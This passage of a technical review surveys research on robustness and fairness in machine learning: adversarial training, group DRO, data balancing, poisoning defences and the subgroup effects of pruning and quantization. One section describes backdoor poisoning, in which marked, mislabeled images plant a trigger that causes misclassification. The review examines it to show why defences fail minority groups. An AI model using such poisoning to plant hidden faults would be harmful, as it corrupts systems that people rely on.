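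A gain of 9 points with so little loss in average accuracy suggests that much of the class gap on CIFAR-10 is avoidable. Results are less encouraging on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset, where robust accuracy in the worst class rose from 1.3% to 2.3%, or about one more image out of the 100 test images in each class.

### Class gaps in 2026

Researchers have published methods for reducing gaps between classes every year since 2021, including some that apply distributionally robust optimization to the classes, but the models that engineers download from public leaderboards usually come from ordinary adversarial training. In *GF-Score*, Shah, Visavadiya and Padala (2026) audited 22 such models without attacking them. Each image gets a score proportional to the model's confidence in the right class minus its confidence in the runner-up, or zero if the model is wrong. The score is a lower bound on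 how much an attacker must alter the image to change the answer. Averaging the scores within each class gives a class-by-class profile of the model's robustness.

Cats were the weakest class in 13 of the 17 CIFAR-10 models, and dogs in the other four. Cars were the strongest class in ten. Two of the five ImageNet models had at least one class with a score of 0.000. Shah and colleagues also found that models with a higher average score tended to have a larger gap between their best and worst classes, which they interpret as a tension between robustness and fairness.

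The paper's own tables allow a milder reading. The higher-scoring models were mostly more equal when inequality was measured relative to the average score, using a version of the Gini coefficient that economists use for incomes. Their weakest classes were also better protected. In the model with the highest average score, cats scored 0.335, which is higher than the average for all images in nine of the other 16 models.

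The gap also depends on how confident a model is. Two models had almost the same robust accuracy on the leaderboard (73.7% and 72.9%), but their average scores were 0.105 and 0.488, and their class gaps were 0.11 and 0.43. A less confident model gives small leads to every class, which shrinks both the average and the gap. Some of the correlation between the two therefore probably reflects the scale of the confidence values, not a conflict between robustness and fairness. None of the CIFAR-10 models used any of the class-wise repairs, so the audit doesn't show how well those work.

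### Groups at different distances from the boundary

When a label describes people, as "will repay" does for loan applicants, a wider class gap means more errors for one kind of applicant. The gap doesn't show how those errors are divided between groups such as women and men, so researchers have to measure each group's errors directly.

Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, compared how far members of different groups lie from a classifier's decision boundary. They call a large difference robustness bias. In one of their drawings, a classifier labels everyone correctly, but an attack of a given strength could change its answer for 70% of one subgroup and 30% of the other. A second classifier is just as accurate, but the same attack could change its answer for only 30% of each subgroup. Measuring accuracy alone would not distinguish the two.

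A group's robust accuracy against an attack of strength τ is the share of the group that the model classifies correctly and that lies further than τ from the boundary. They calculate this for each τ and plot one curve per group. The areas under the curves can then be compared without choosing a single attack strength.

For a simple linear model, the distances can be calculated exactly. For deep networks, Nanda and colleagues took an upper estimate from the smallest alteration that an attack could find, and a lower estimate from a method that certifies a safe distance around each image. They checked two attacks on the linear model, using 151 classes and groups from five datasets. The attacks correctly showed whether a class or group was more or less robust than the rest in 125 of the 151 cases. An audit based on attacks could therefore pick the wrong group as vulnerable in about one case out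 of six.

Nanda and colleagues applied these measures to two collections of face photographs, using models that predict a person's age group. On one collection, they found robustness bias in the linear model for people labeled Black but not for women. On the other, they found a minor bias for women. They consider predicting age from a face a flawed task and used it only to illustrate the problem. Their results show that groups can differ in robustness without adversarial training, so researchers need a standard model for comparison before they can attribute such a difference to adversarial training.

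### Hiring until nobody qualifies

Researchers have made that comparison in experiments on tables of personal data. Several of these experiments use the Adult dataset, US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. According to Rivas and Frank, Sooksatra and Rivas showed in 2021 that adversarial training can make a model on this dataset less fair by a measure based on equalized odds, which compares both true-positive and false-positive rates between groups.

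Minch, Vu and Warren (2024), in *Fast & Fair*, hoped for the opposite effect. They invented a hiring dataset in which two scores determine who is qualified. To imitate unequal access to training, they raised everyone's scores in group B and lowered everyone's in group A, but left the correct decisions unchanged. A standard linear model then accepted some unqualified people from B and rejected some qualified people from A. The researchers retrained the model against attacks of different strengths and measured the gaps between the groups in approval rates, error rates and how often its decisions were right.

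Against weak attacks, robust training widened many of the gaps in the training data. At a strength of 0.18, which lets an attacker move an applicant almost a fifth of the way along the 0-to-1 score scale, all of the gaps were narrower than under standard training, while test accuracy fell from about 78% to 73%. The robust model raised its standard for everyone. It no longer hired most of the unqualified people from B, but it also rejected many more of B's qualified people, and A gained nothing. This is levelling down, and Minch and colleagues acknowledge that the method only hurts the advantaged group.

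With a strength of 0.2 and twice as many rounds of training, the model hired nobody, so the gaps in hiring rates and true-positive rates were zero. Because the strength and the length of training changed together, the experiment doesn't show which change caused this. It does confirm in practice that guarding against large enough alterations can lead to a model that rejects everyone.

Random alterations of the same size left the gaps almost unchanged, so the effect came from training against the worst alteration, not from noise. The results on real data were weaker. On the Adult dataset, robust training narrowed three of the six gaps Minch and colleagues measured, and accuracy fell as the attacks grew stronger. On records of law students, it barely changed the gaps but still reduced accuracy somewhat.

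### Robust training with a limit on unequal approval

Rivas and Frank ran the most detailed of these experiments on Adult in 2026. Removing incomplete records left 45,222 people. They trained a linear model (logistic regression) and a small neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units. Neither model received a person's sex as an input, but Rivas and Frank used it to compare the groups.

The attacker could alter only six numerical entries, such as age, weekly hours and capital gains, and not categories such as occupation. The strongest attack could move each entry by 0.3 standard deviations. The whole procedure was repeated three times for every method, with a different random seed and a new split of the records each time: 60% for training, 20% for choosing the model and 20% for testing.

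They compared standard training, adversarial training, and adversarial training with a "parity budget". The budget limits the squared difference between the average probability of a high income that the model predicts for men and the average it predicts for women. A budget of 0.015 allows the averages to differ by up to about 12 percentage points, the square root of 0.015. While the model exceeds the budget, the loss includes a penalty that grows with each pass through the data. During training, they calculated the difference on attacked records.

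The table gives averages over the three seeds in percentage points, with the linear model first and the network second. The last two columns are the men's rate minus the women's. A positive prediction is a predicted income above $50,000.

| Training and test input | Balanced accuracy | Demographic-parity difference | Equal-opportunity difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, unaltered | 76.5 / 78.3 | 19.0 / 18.6 | 12.2 / 8.0 |
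| Standard, strongest attack | 64.1 / 62.8 | 23.9 / 24.2 | 14.0 / 6.4 |
| Adversarial, unaltered | 74.0 / 77.5 | 18.5 / 18.3 | 17.3 / 8.7 |
| Adversarial, strongest attack | 71.9 / 74.2 | 19.2 / 18.9 | 16.1 / 9.9 |
| With parity budget, unaltered | 69.1 / 74.3 | 9.1 / 10.0 | −3.0 / −8.7 |
| With parity budget, strongest attack | 67.3 / 71.1 | 9.2 / 9.6 | −2.7 / −9.8 |

Under standard training, the strongest attack widened the demographic-parity difference by 4.9 points for the linear model and 5.6 for the network. Adversarial training cut these increases by 86% and 90%, to 0.7 and 0.6 points. The difference on unaltered records stayed above 18 points.

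The demographic-parity difference stayed there because adversarial training aims at correct predictions, and nothing in it pushes the difference toward zero. The published group rates imply that about 31% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes, so a model that made no mistakes would have a difference of about 20 points.

The results are less favorable when measured by the equal-opportunity difference. On unaltered records, adversarial training widened this difference by 5 points in the linear model, as the true-positive rate fell from 61.6% to 57.6% for men and from 49.4% to 40.2% for women. The false-positive rates, which can also be calculated from the group results, hardly changed.

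High earners are the smaller class, and they lost accuracy while low earners didn't, which matches the theory about classes. But the theory doesn't explain why high-earning women lost more than twice as much as high-earning men. Both losses were smaller in the network, at 1.7 points for men and 2.5 for women.

Under the strongest attack, adversarial training gave both groups higher average true-positive rates than standard training did, but the increase was larger for men. In all six pairs of runs, adversarial training produced a smaller demographic-parity difference and a larger equal-opportunity difference than standard training.

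The success rate of attacks gives yet another result, with men as the less robust group. In the standard linear model, the strongest attack overturned 18.9% of the correct predictions for men and 6.3% of those for women. But most women in the data have low incomes, and the model predicts a high income for few of them. Among high earners, the attack lowered the true-positive rate by 14 percentage points for women and 12 for men.

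### What the parity budget changed

With a budget of 0.015, the demographic-parity difference fell by about half, and balanced accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points. Under the strongest attack, both models were still more accurate than those from standard training, but on unaltered records the linear model was about 7 points less accurate and the network about 4.

The budget also reversed the equal-opportunity difference. In the linear model, the true-positive rate fell from 57.6% to 41.8% for men and rose from 40.2% to 44.8% for women. Women who were qualified in the lender's terms gained, but qualified men lost over three times as much. In the network, men's rate fell by 11 points and women's rose by 6.

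Tighter budgets enlarged the reversal. At the tightest budget, 0.005, women's true-positive rate on unaltered records was 18 points higher than men's in the linear model and 22 points higher in the network. The linear model's balanced accuracy had dropped to 61%. Between the loosest and tightest budgets, the average difference changed sign for both models at all four attack strengths. In individual runs, the sign changed in 18 of 24 cases. At a budget of 0.015, one of the three linear models still favored men by 3 points under the strongest attack. Three seeds are enough to show that tight budgets reverse the difference on average, but too few to locate the budget at which it would be zero.

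Some of the lost accuracy may be avoidable. Under the strongest attack, the budget only slightly lowered the probability that the model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner, from 85.7% to 85.4% in the linear model and from 87.0% to 86.5% in the network. The models thus ranked people almost as well as before, and most of the loss in balanced accuracy came from applying the same 50% cut-off to changed probabilities. Rivas and Frank didn't test other cut-offs.

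Rivas and Frank also didn't test standard training with the same budget, so it is unclear how much of the reversal is related to robustness. A parity limit might have the same effect on any model trained on these records. The attack is also artificial, because it can raise a person's years of education without changing the recorded degree, and one of the six entries it may alter is a weight that census officials assign to each record. They present the work as a controlled study of one old dataset with a binary record of sex, and don't claim that the figures apply elsewhere.

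### When a fairness method makes attacks easier

Fairness methods can also affect robustness. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (2022) proves, under its assumptions, that a fairness constraint reduces the average distance between test cases and the decision boundary. In the paper's experiments, this distance fell sharply. The fair models made more ordinary errors than the standard ones, and their boundary errors were up to 9% larger.

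An example shows how a fairer cut-off can bring more people within an attacker's reach. Suppose 90% of applicants belong to group A and 10% to group B, and half of each group is qualified. In A, scores average −3 for unqualified people and +3 for qualified people. In B, both averages are 2 points lower, at −5 and +1. Each of these four sets of scores has a standard deviation of 1.

| Cut-off | Error in A | Error in B | Error in A under attack | Error in B under attack | Average error under attack |
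| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.47 (fewest errors) | 0.3% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 16.0% | 4.7% |
| −1 (equal accuracy) | 1.1% | 1.1% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |

The attacker here can change scores by up to 1. The fair cut-off is closer to the unqualified people in A, who make up 45% of all applicants, so the average error under attack rises from 4.7% to 8.0%. But the error under attack falls by half for group B, which the fair model was meant to help.

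Other fairness methods may put that group at greater risk. Cresswell cites research in which giving underrepresented groups more influence over training made them more susceptible to attack.

The conflict also doesn't appear in every experiment. When Rivas and Frank added the parity budget to adversarial training, the share of correct predictions that the strongest attack could overturn fell slightly, from 2.4% to 1.9% in the linear model and from 3.3% to 3.0% in the network. Their models were trained with the fairness limit and the attacks together, whereas adding a constraint to standard training doesn't train the model to keep people away from the decision boundary.

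## Experiments that train for the worst-off group

Group DRO, which trains a model to minimize its loss on the worst-off of several named groups, provides the strongest evidence that robust training can help a minority. On two collections of photographs, it raised accuracy in the worst group from 64% and 48% to about 90%, while average accuracy fell by 2 to 4 points. Later methods achieved much of this gain with less work, but nearly all still need group labels for at least some examples.

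### Birds on the wrong background

A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds for most of the training data but has nothing to do with what the model should recognize. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) built a dataset called Waterbirds to study one. They pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds, and the model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land.

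A rule that uses only the background gets 95% of these images right but every image in the two small groups wrong. Standard training minimizes the average loss, and once a model uses this shortcut, learning about the birds themselves reduces that loss only slightly.

Sagawa and colleagues used two other datasets with the same structure. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so a model trained to detect blond hair can use a person's sex as a shortcut. MultiNLI consists of pairs of sentences, and the model decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. When the second sentence contains a word such as "never", the pair is a contradiction 76% of the time, compared with 30% otherwise.

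### Two updates of the weights

Group DRO gives each group g a weight q_g. At each step, it computes every group's average loss L_g and multiplies that group's weight by exp(η · L_g), where η controls how fast the weights change. It then divides all the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1, and moves the model's parameters a small step in the direction that most reduces the weighted loss, which is the sum of q_g · L_g over all groups.

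The table shows two rounds with invented losses and equal starting weights of 25%. It uses η = 0.5, which is larger than usual, to make the changes easy to see.

| Group | Share of images | First loss | New weight | Second loss | New weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 0.1 | 16.4% | 0.2 | 12.0% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 0.8 | 23.2% | 0.7 | 21.9% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 0.3 | 18.1% | 0.4 | 14.7% |
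| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 2.0 | 42.3% | 1.2 | 51.3% |

In the first round, the factor for waterbirds on land is exp(0.5 × 2.0) = 2.72. The four factors add up to 6.42, so this group's weight becomes 2.72 / 6.42 = 42.3%. The model then takes a step that mostly benefits this group, and the group's loss falls to 1.2. That is still the highest loss, so the group's weight rises again, to 51.3%. Each photograph of a waterbird on land now counts about 266 times as much as one of a landbird on land.

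Sagawa and colleagues' version of group DRO draws one group at random at each step, changes only that group's weight, and then rescales the weights. An earlier algorithm always picked the group with the highest loss, which they found unstable. Training with group DRO takes less than 5% longer than standard training.

### Gains for the smallest groups

Sagawa and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which gives every group the same fixed total weight throughout training. After tuning each method, they measured these accuracies:

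| Dataset | Standard training: average, worst group | Fixed equal weights: average, worst group | Group DRO: average, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 97.0%, 63.7% | 95.1%, 88.0% | 93.5%, 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9%, 47.8% | 92.9%, 83.3% | 92.9%, 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8%, 66.4% | 81.2%, 64.8% | 81.4%, 77.7% |

The worst group gains a great deal, so this isn't levelling down, but the majority does worse. Suppose 10,000 new images have the same group proportions as the Waterbirds training set, and waterbirds on land are the standard model's worst group. The standard model gets about 42 of the 117 waterbirds on land wrong, and the group DRO model gets at most 10 wrong. But total mistakes rise from 300 with the standard model to 650 with group DRO. Group DRO is the better choice only if mistakes in the small group matter much more than other mistakes, or if the small group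 may be more common in use than in training.

### Why large networks needed restraint

With the usual training settings, group DRO helped little, because a large network can fit all its training data, leaving almost no loss in any group. On CelebA, standard training and group DRO both reached at least 99.9% accuracy on the worst group's training images but only 41.1% on new images from that group. Group DRO helped more on Waterbirds, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9%.

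Sagawa and colleagues got the larger gains through regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data. They either stopped training early or used a much heavier penalty on large weights, 10,000 times the usual one for Waterbirds. A network regularized this strongly can't fit every image, so the training objective determines which images it gets wrong. With the heavy penalty, models trained the standard way classified only 35.7% of the worst group's training images and 21.3% of its new images correctly. Models trained with group DRO classified 97.5% and 84.6% correctly. Strong regularization alone greatly lowered accuracy for the smallest group, but it also allowed group DRO to help.

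Small groups still lost more accuracy than large ones between training and testing. In the group DRO model for Waterbirds, accuracy on new images was 15.4 points lower than on training images for the smallest group, but 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a constant that the engineer chooses. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss of the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 to that of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. C = 4 was too large, and the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones.

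### Throwing data away

If the problem is that 56 images are outnumbered by thousands, one remedy is to delete most of the others. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Youbi Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) discarded examples at random until every group was the size of the smallest, then used standard training on the rest. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

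| Dataset | Examples kept | Standard training | Balanced subset | Group DRO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waterbirds | 224 of 4,795 | 85.5% | 89.1% | 87.1% |
| CelebA | 5,548 of 162,770 | 79.7% | 85.6% | 86.9% |
| CivilComments | 50,924 of 269,038 | 61.3% | 71.8% | 69.9% |
| MultiNLI | 9,126 of 206,175 | 67.6% | 68.9% | 78.0% |

The last two columns differ by no more than the variation between runs, except on MultiNLI. Training on the balanced subsets was also about seven times faster.

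Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on held-out data. Standard training did much better in their experiments than in Sagawa and colleagues', reaching 85.5% on Waterbirds instead of 63.7%. The wider search is probably why group DRO's lead over standard training shrank from 28 points to 2 on Waterbirds and from 41 to 7 on CelebA. The lead stayed at about 10 points on MultiNLI.

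Group DRO did much better than balancing on MultiNLI, where only 7% of the sentence pairs contain a negation word. Relying on negation words as a shortcut helps with only a few of the examples, so the model has to learn other things anyway. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues suggest that balancing therefore hurts more by discarding data than it helps by removing the shortcut, whereas group DRO can adjust its weights during training.

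Sagawa and colleagues had already proved that if the loss is a convex function of the parameters, as it is for a simple linear classifier, training with some fixed set of group weights gives the same model as group DRO. For deep networks there may be no such weights, and even when they exist, finding them is as hard as solving the group DRO problem.

### How much of each group to collect

Exact balance may not be necessary either. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a Gaussian model with one feature tied to the right answer and another tied to something like the background. They calculated the average of the four groups' accuracies for thousands of mixes. Full balance scored 92.1%, but a tenth of all mixes, including some far from balanced, scored above 91.8%.

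A mix of 30% landbirds on land, 30% landbirds on water and 20% each of waterbirds on land and on water shows the reason most clearly. The background gives no information about the bird, so there is no shortcut to learn. Pan and colleagues' formula gives an average accuracy of 91.9%, but accuracy in the worst group is 89.8% instead of 92.1%, because the boundary moves slightly toward the rarer class. A mix can therefore be nearly as good on average but worse for the smaller class.

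Pan and colleagues then trained networks on 343 mixes from each of four datasets of images and text, and again found unbalanced mixes among the best. They also used the formula to calculate which change in the group shares would raise the average accuracy fastest. In one test on a version of Waterbirds, repeating images from the small groups until all groups were the same size left worst-group accuracy at 36.6%, about where it started. Repeating images to reach the calculated mix raised it to 54.1%. They picked this starting mix because the theory predicted a large difference there, so the typical benefit is probably smaller. The method could still be a better guide than aiming for equal numbers for someone who can pay to label a few thousand more examples.

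### Trees on tables of personal data

Group DRO helps less on ordinary tables of personal data. Such tables are usually modelled with tree ensembles, which add up the results of many decision trees, each a short series of questions such as "Is income above 40,000?". In *Subgroup Robustness Grows On Trees*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2022) compared tree ensembles with group DRO, several other robust methods and several fairness methods. They trained more than 340,000 model configurations on eight datasets, with groups mostly defined by race and sex.

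The tree ensembles matched or beat every other method in average accuracy, worst-group accuracy and accuracy disparity, although their training takes no account of groups. On three of the four largest datasets, XGBoost, a popular tree method, had significantly better average and worst-group accuracy than group DRO. Another method had higher worst-group accuracy than the trees in two cases, but neither difference was statistically significant. On the largest dataset, training 12,000 XGBoost models took one day on an ordinary processor, while training 3,250 models with one form of DRO took 58 days on a graphics processor.

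All the robust methods in the comparison used neural networks, because they need a model whose loss changes smoothly with its parameters. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the training objective from that of the model type, and Gardner and colleagues don't settle the cause. They think trees probably do well for small groups because they do well overall on this kind of data. Across their models, average and worst-group accuracy had a typical correlation of 0.87.

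On Waterbirds, the standard model had higher average accuracy and the group DRO model had higher worst-group accuracy, because the image background is a shortcut that helps on most images and misleads on the rest. Where there is no such shortcut, any better model may help a minority group more than a robust objective would.

The worst-group accuracy of the robust models also depended on how Gardner and colleagues chose among them. It could be much lower when they selected a DRO model by its average loss on the worst-served part of the data than when they selected it by ordinary accuracy. The selection criterion made little difference for tree-based models.

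### When a group itself changes

Group DRO protects against changes in the proportions of the same groups. It assumes that the few training examples from a minority are typical of that minority. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, tested a case where they are not. Of the blond men in CelebA, they used only those without glasses for training and only those with glasses for testing. Worst-group accuracy under group DRO fell from 89.3% to 59.8%.

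Their remedy combines group DRO with a form of adversarial training. Before computing a group's loss, the algorithm alters the network's internal representation of each image to raise that loss. The limit on this change is proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of training images in the group. On Waterbirds, the limit for the smallest group is about eight times that for the largest. The method raised worst-group accuracy on the men with glasses to 72.1%, still 18 points below its result on the original data. Average accuracy was about 1 point lower than with group DRO.

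In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to the Adult census records. They trained on data with equal numbers at every level of education and tested on the natural mix. Their six groups combined race with income class. Worst-group accuracy was 8% with standard training, 3% with DRO without groups, 56% with group DRO and 61% with their extension of it.

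The size of these gains may be misleading. The standard model was right about nearly everyone in its best group and almost nobody in its worst, which suggests that it predicted a low income for nearly everyone. Group DRO may have corrected an imbalance between income classes more than one between races. The baseline also looks weak, since standard linear models in Rivas and Frank's experiment on the same records correctly classified about half of the high-earning women. Comparing the extension with group DRO is more informative. When Konti and colleagues varied the share of highly educated people in the test data from 10% to 90%, worst-group accuracy was about 40% to 45% with group DRO and 60% to 63% with the extension.

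### When nobody has recorded the groups

Many datasets contain no group labels, because collecting them costs money or would invade people's privacy. A method called Just Train Twice is meant to work without them. It first trains a model that is kept from fitting the data closely, which tends to learn only the shortcut, and collects the training examples that model gets wrong. It then trains a second model on data in which those examples are repeated many times.

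Methods of this kind can come close to group DRO. On CelebA, Jo and colleagues report worst-group accuracy of 47.7% with standard training, 81.5% with Just Train Twice and 89.3% with group DRO. SSA, which uses a small set of group-labeled examples to infer the groups of the rest, reached 89.8%. But in a better-tuned comparison by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, Just Train Twice scored 75.6% on CelebA, 4 points below standard training, and scores varied widely between runs.

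Even these methods usually need group labels on some held-out data, which engineers use to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When Youbi Idrissi and colleagues made these choices by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method (15 for group DRO and 16 for standard training). They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it, which helps engineers who can label only a few thousand examples.

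Choosing when to stop training is especially hard for DRO without group labels. Zhai and colleagues measured how much accuracy on CelebA varied from one pass through the training data to the next. With standard training, the standard deviation was 0.7 points for average accuracy and 8.6 points for worst-group accuracy. With CVaR, which trains on the share of the data with the highest loss, they were 11.5 and 21.5 points. An engineer who stops one pass too early or too late can end up with a much worse model and, without group labels, may not notice.

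The outlier-trimming method DORO reduced the two standard deviations to 4.0 and 16.8 points. It worked best when it ignored about 0.5% of the data, and accuracy fell when it ignored too much. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) criticizes the algorithm for lacking a guarantee that it settles on a solution, and shows that it can fail even to estimate an average from partly corrupted data.

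### Rare examples and poisoned ones

In a poisoning attack, an attacker adds examples to a training set to give the model a hidden fault. In one common version, the added images carry a small mark and a wrong label, so the trained model misclassifies any image with that mark. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, found that defences against poisoning wrongly treat minority examples as poison, and that methods for helping unlabeled minorities wrongly treat poison as minority examples.

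In their version of this attack on Waterbirds, the poison consists of landbirds on land with the mark and the label "waterbird". A genuine waterbird on land has the same label and the same kind of background. A model that relies on the background treats both as landbirds with the wrong label, so both have a high loss. They are also about equally rare, with about 48 poisoned images (1% of the training set) and 56 waterbirds on land.

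Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the poison has a higher loss than the genuine minority. Suppose a model gives landbirds on land, its easiest group, a 95% probability of being landbirds. If an attacker relabels some of them as waterbirds, the model gives the new label a probability of only 5%, and the loss is −log 0.05, or 3.0. If the model gives genuine waterbirds on land a 20% probability of being waterbirds, their loss is 1.6. Any loss cut-off low enough to include the genuine minority will also include the poison.

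Just Train Twice behaved as this predicts. On Waterbirds, it selected for repetition 98.5% of the poisoned examples, 94.6% of the waterbirds on land and 5% of the examples in the large groups. On CelebA, the attack succeeded 97.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% when the researchers removed the poisoned examples from the selection by hand.

They also tested a defence that removes images affecting the model's parameters in a way few others do. It stopped the marked-image attack, but it removed most of the smallest group along with the poison. On a tenth of CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 40.5%, compared with 54.8% when the researchers prevented the defence from removing minority images. This 14.3-point loss was the largest they measured. Losses on Waterbirds were 3 to 7 points, within the variation between runs. Average accuracy on CelebA was about 94% with or without the minority images,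 so it did not reflect the drop in worst-group accuracy.

Combining a poisoning defence with a group method didn't solve the problem. A strict defence removed so many minority images that the group method had few left to repeat, and a lenient one left enough poison for the group method to amplify. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues suggest that a defence might do better if it compared new data with a small, clean set with equal numbers from every group, though someone would first have to find and label the minority examples for that set.

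Honest labeling mistakes can have a similar effect, even when every example has a group label. If annotators mistook 1% of the landbirds on land for waterbirds, 35 wrong images would join the 56 genuine waterbirds on land and make up 38% of that group. Group DRO would then give the wrong images the same high weight as the genuine ones. Waterbirds contains such mistakes because its creators counted three landbird species as waterbirds. When Jo and colleagues used corrected labels, worst-group accuracy under group DRO rose from 90.6% to 94.1%. Less serious errors may do little harm, since Sagawa and colleagues report that group DRO kept a high worst-group accuracy in experiments with imperfectly defined groups.

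## Experiments that alter a model's parameters

Engineers often change a model's parameters after training, usually to fit the model onto phones and cheaper computers. Removing most of the weights from a network that classifies faces sharply reduced accuracy for the smallest group but not for the largest. Rounding the weights of language models made stereotyped answers more common for some groups and less common for others, often with little change in the average. The studies differ on how much rounding is safe.

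### Pruning and rounding

Suppose one weight in a model is 0.300, and all the weights lie between −1 and 1. At 8 bits, the nearest of the 256 available levels is 0.302, so rounding changes the weight by 0.002. At 4 bits, the nearest of the 16 levels is 0.333, so rounding changes it by 0.033. Pruning sets the weight to zero, a change of 0.300. Engineers usually prune the weights closest to zero because pruning changes those the least.

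The simplest way to quantize a model is to round each weight to the nearest level. GPTQ, a common alternative described in *Fair-GPTQ* (Proskurina, Metzler and Velcin, 2025), partly corrects the errors that rounding introduces. It rounds one column of weights at a time and adjusts the columns it hasn't rounded yet to keep each layer's output on a sample of text close to the original. If two inputs almost always have the same value and rounding raises the weight of one by 0.033, lowering the other's weight by 0.033 cancels most of the error. The correction depends on the sample, so a kind of text that rarely occurs in it has little influence on which errors GPTQ cancels.

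### Why a small group's loss moves more

Tran, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Pruning has a disparate impact on model accuracy*, derive a limit on how much a group can lose when someone changes a trained model's weights from θ to θ + ν. If L_g is the average loss of group g, then

L_g(θ + ν) − L_g(θ) ≤ ‖∇L_g‖ · ‖ν‖ + ½ λ_g · ‖ν‖² + terms of order ‖ν‖³

The gradient ∇L_g is the slope of the group's loss at the trained weights. The curvature λ_g measures how quickly that slope changes in the direction where it changes fastest. The formula approximates the loss with a parabola, so it is least reliable for heavy pruning, where ν is large.

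Small groups tend to have steeper slopes because standard training stops where the average loss is flat. If group A makes up 90% of the data and group B 10%, then 0.9 · ∇L_A + 0.1 · ∇L_B = 0 at that point, so B's slope is nine times as steep as A's and points the opposite way. With three or more groups, the slopes can cancel in other ways, so a small group need not have a steep one. In Tran and colleagues' face data, however, the smaller groups had steeper slopes.

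Curvature depends on how close people are to the decision boundary. For a model that gives a yes-or-no answer with probability p, Tran and colleagues prove an upper bound on a group's curvature. One term of the bound contains p(1 − p), and another grows with the group's errors. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the boundary, where p is 50%, and about 0.01 where p is 99%. Standard training places the boundary closer to a rare class, as the Gaussian proofs showed, so small groups often have higher curvature as well.

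Suppose only one weight changes, by ν. Group A's loss has a slope of −0.1 and a curvature of 1, and group B's has a slope of 0.9 and a curvature of 4. Each group's loss then changes by slope × ν + ½ × curvature × ν².

| Change in the weight | Change in A's loss | Change in B's loss | Change in average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.2 | 0 | +0.26 | +0.026 |
| −0.2 | +0.04 | −0.10 | +0.026 |

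The average loss rises by the same small amount either way, but B's loss can rise by 0.26 or fall by 0.10. The mechanism therefore predicts that a minority's results will change more than the majority's, but not that they will always get worse. Tran and colleagues' limit uses only the size of the slope, so it doesn't distinguish between the two rows.

The curvature term raises the loss in both rows and grows with the square of the change. Using 8 bits instead of 4 makes the largest rounding error 17 times smaller. If the change of +0.2 shrinks by that factor, B's loss rises by only 0.011.

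### Pruned face classifiers

Tran and colleagues trained networks to classify people's ethnicity in UTKFace, a collection of face photographs, and then pruned the smallest weights. About 42% of the photographs show White people, and about 7% show people in a category called "Others". As they pruned more weights, accuracy for White people held steady and then rose at the highest levels of pruning, while accuracy for Others fell sharply.

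The network in this experiment predicts ethnicity, and the groups being compared are also defined by ethnicity. A pruned network that predicted "White" more often, regardless of who was in the picture, would produce the same pattern. The result may therefore come from the network defaulting to the majority label.

In another experiment, the model still predicted ethnicity, but the researchers compared its accuracy across age groups. Without any correction, the gap between the best and worst age groups was 17.9 percentage points after they pruned 30% of the weights and 13.4 points after they pruned 90%. Average accuracy was about 55% both times. So pruning more weights doesn't always widen the gaps between groups.

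Their remedy retrains the network while requiring each group's loss to equal the loss on the whole dataset. After 90% pruning, it reduced the age gap from 13.4 to 5.0 points but lowered average accuracy from 55.9% to 47.2%. The average fell by about as much as the gap narrowed, which suggests that some of the improvement was levelling down. After 70% pruning, the gap was slightly wider with the remedy than without it.

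Hashemizadeh, Farnadi and colleagues (2023), in *Balancing Act*, argue that equal loss is the wrong target because the original network may already treat groups unequally. They instead limit how much accuracy each group may lose through pruning. If accuracy falls by 2 points across the whole dataset and the tolerance is 3 points, no group may lose more than 5. While a group exceeds its limit, its errors count increasingly in training. A small group may have only a few examples in each training batch, so the algorithm estimates its accuracy from the most recent examples across several batches.

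The table shows how many more points of accuracy the worst-affected group lost than the whole dataset. In CIFAR-100, the groups are the 100 classes.

| Dataset and share of weights pruned | Ordinary retraining: training images, new images | With a limit for each group: training images, new images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UTKFace, race and gender combined, 90% | 10.0, 3.1 | 1.0, 2.3 |
| UTKFace, race and gender combined, 92.5% | 30.7, 3.6 | 2.3, 3.3 |
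| CIFAR-100, 92.5% | 3.0, 14.3 | 1.6, 13.8 |

The method met its targets on the training images, but on new images the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. Hashemizadeh and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they tested, including their own, corrects the disparity on unseen data. Sagawa and colleagues had a similar problem with group DRO. When a network classifies 99.8% of its training images correctly, as the pruned CIFAR-100 network did, a constraint has almost no training errors to redistribute.

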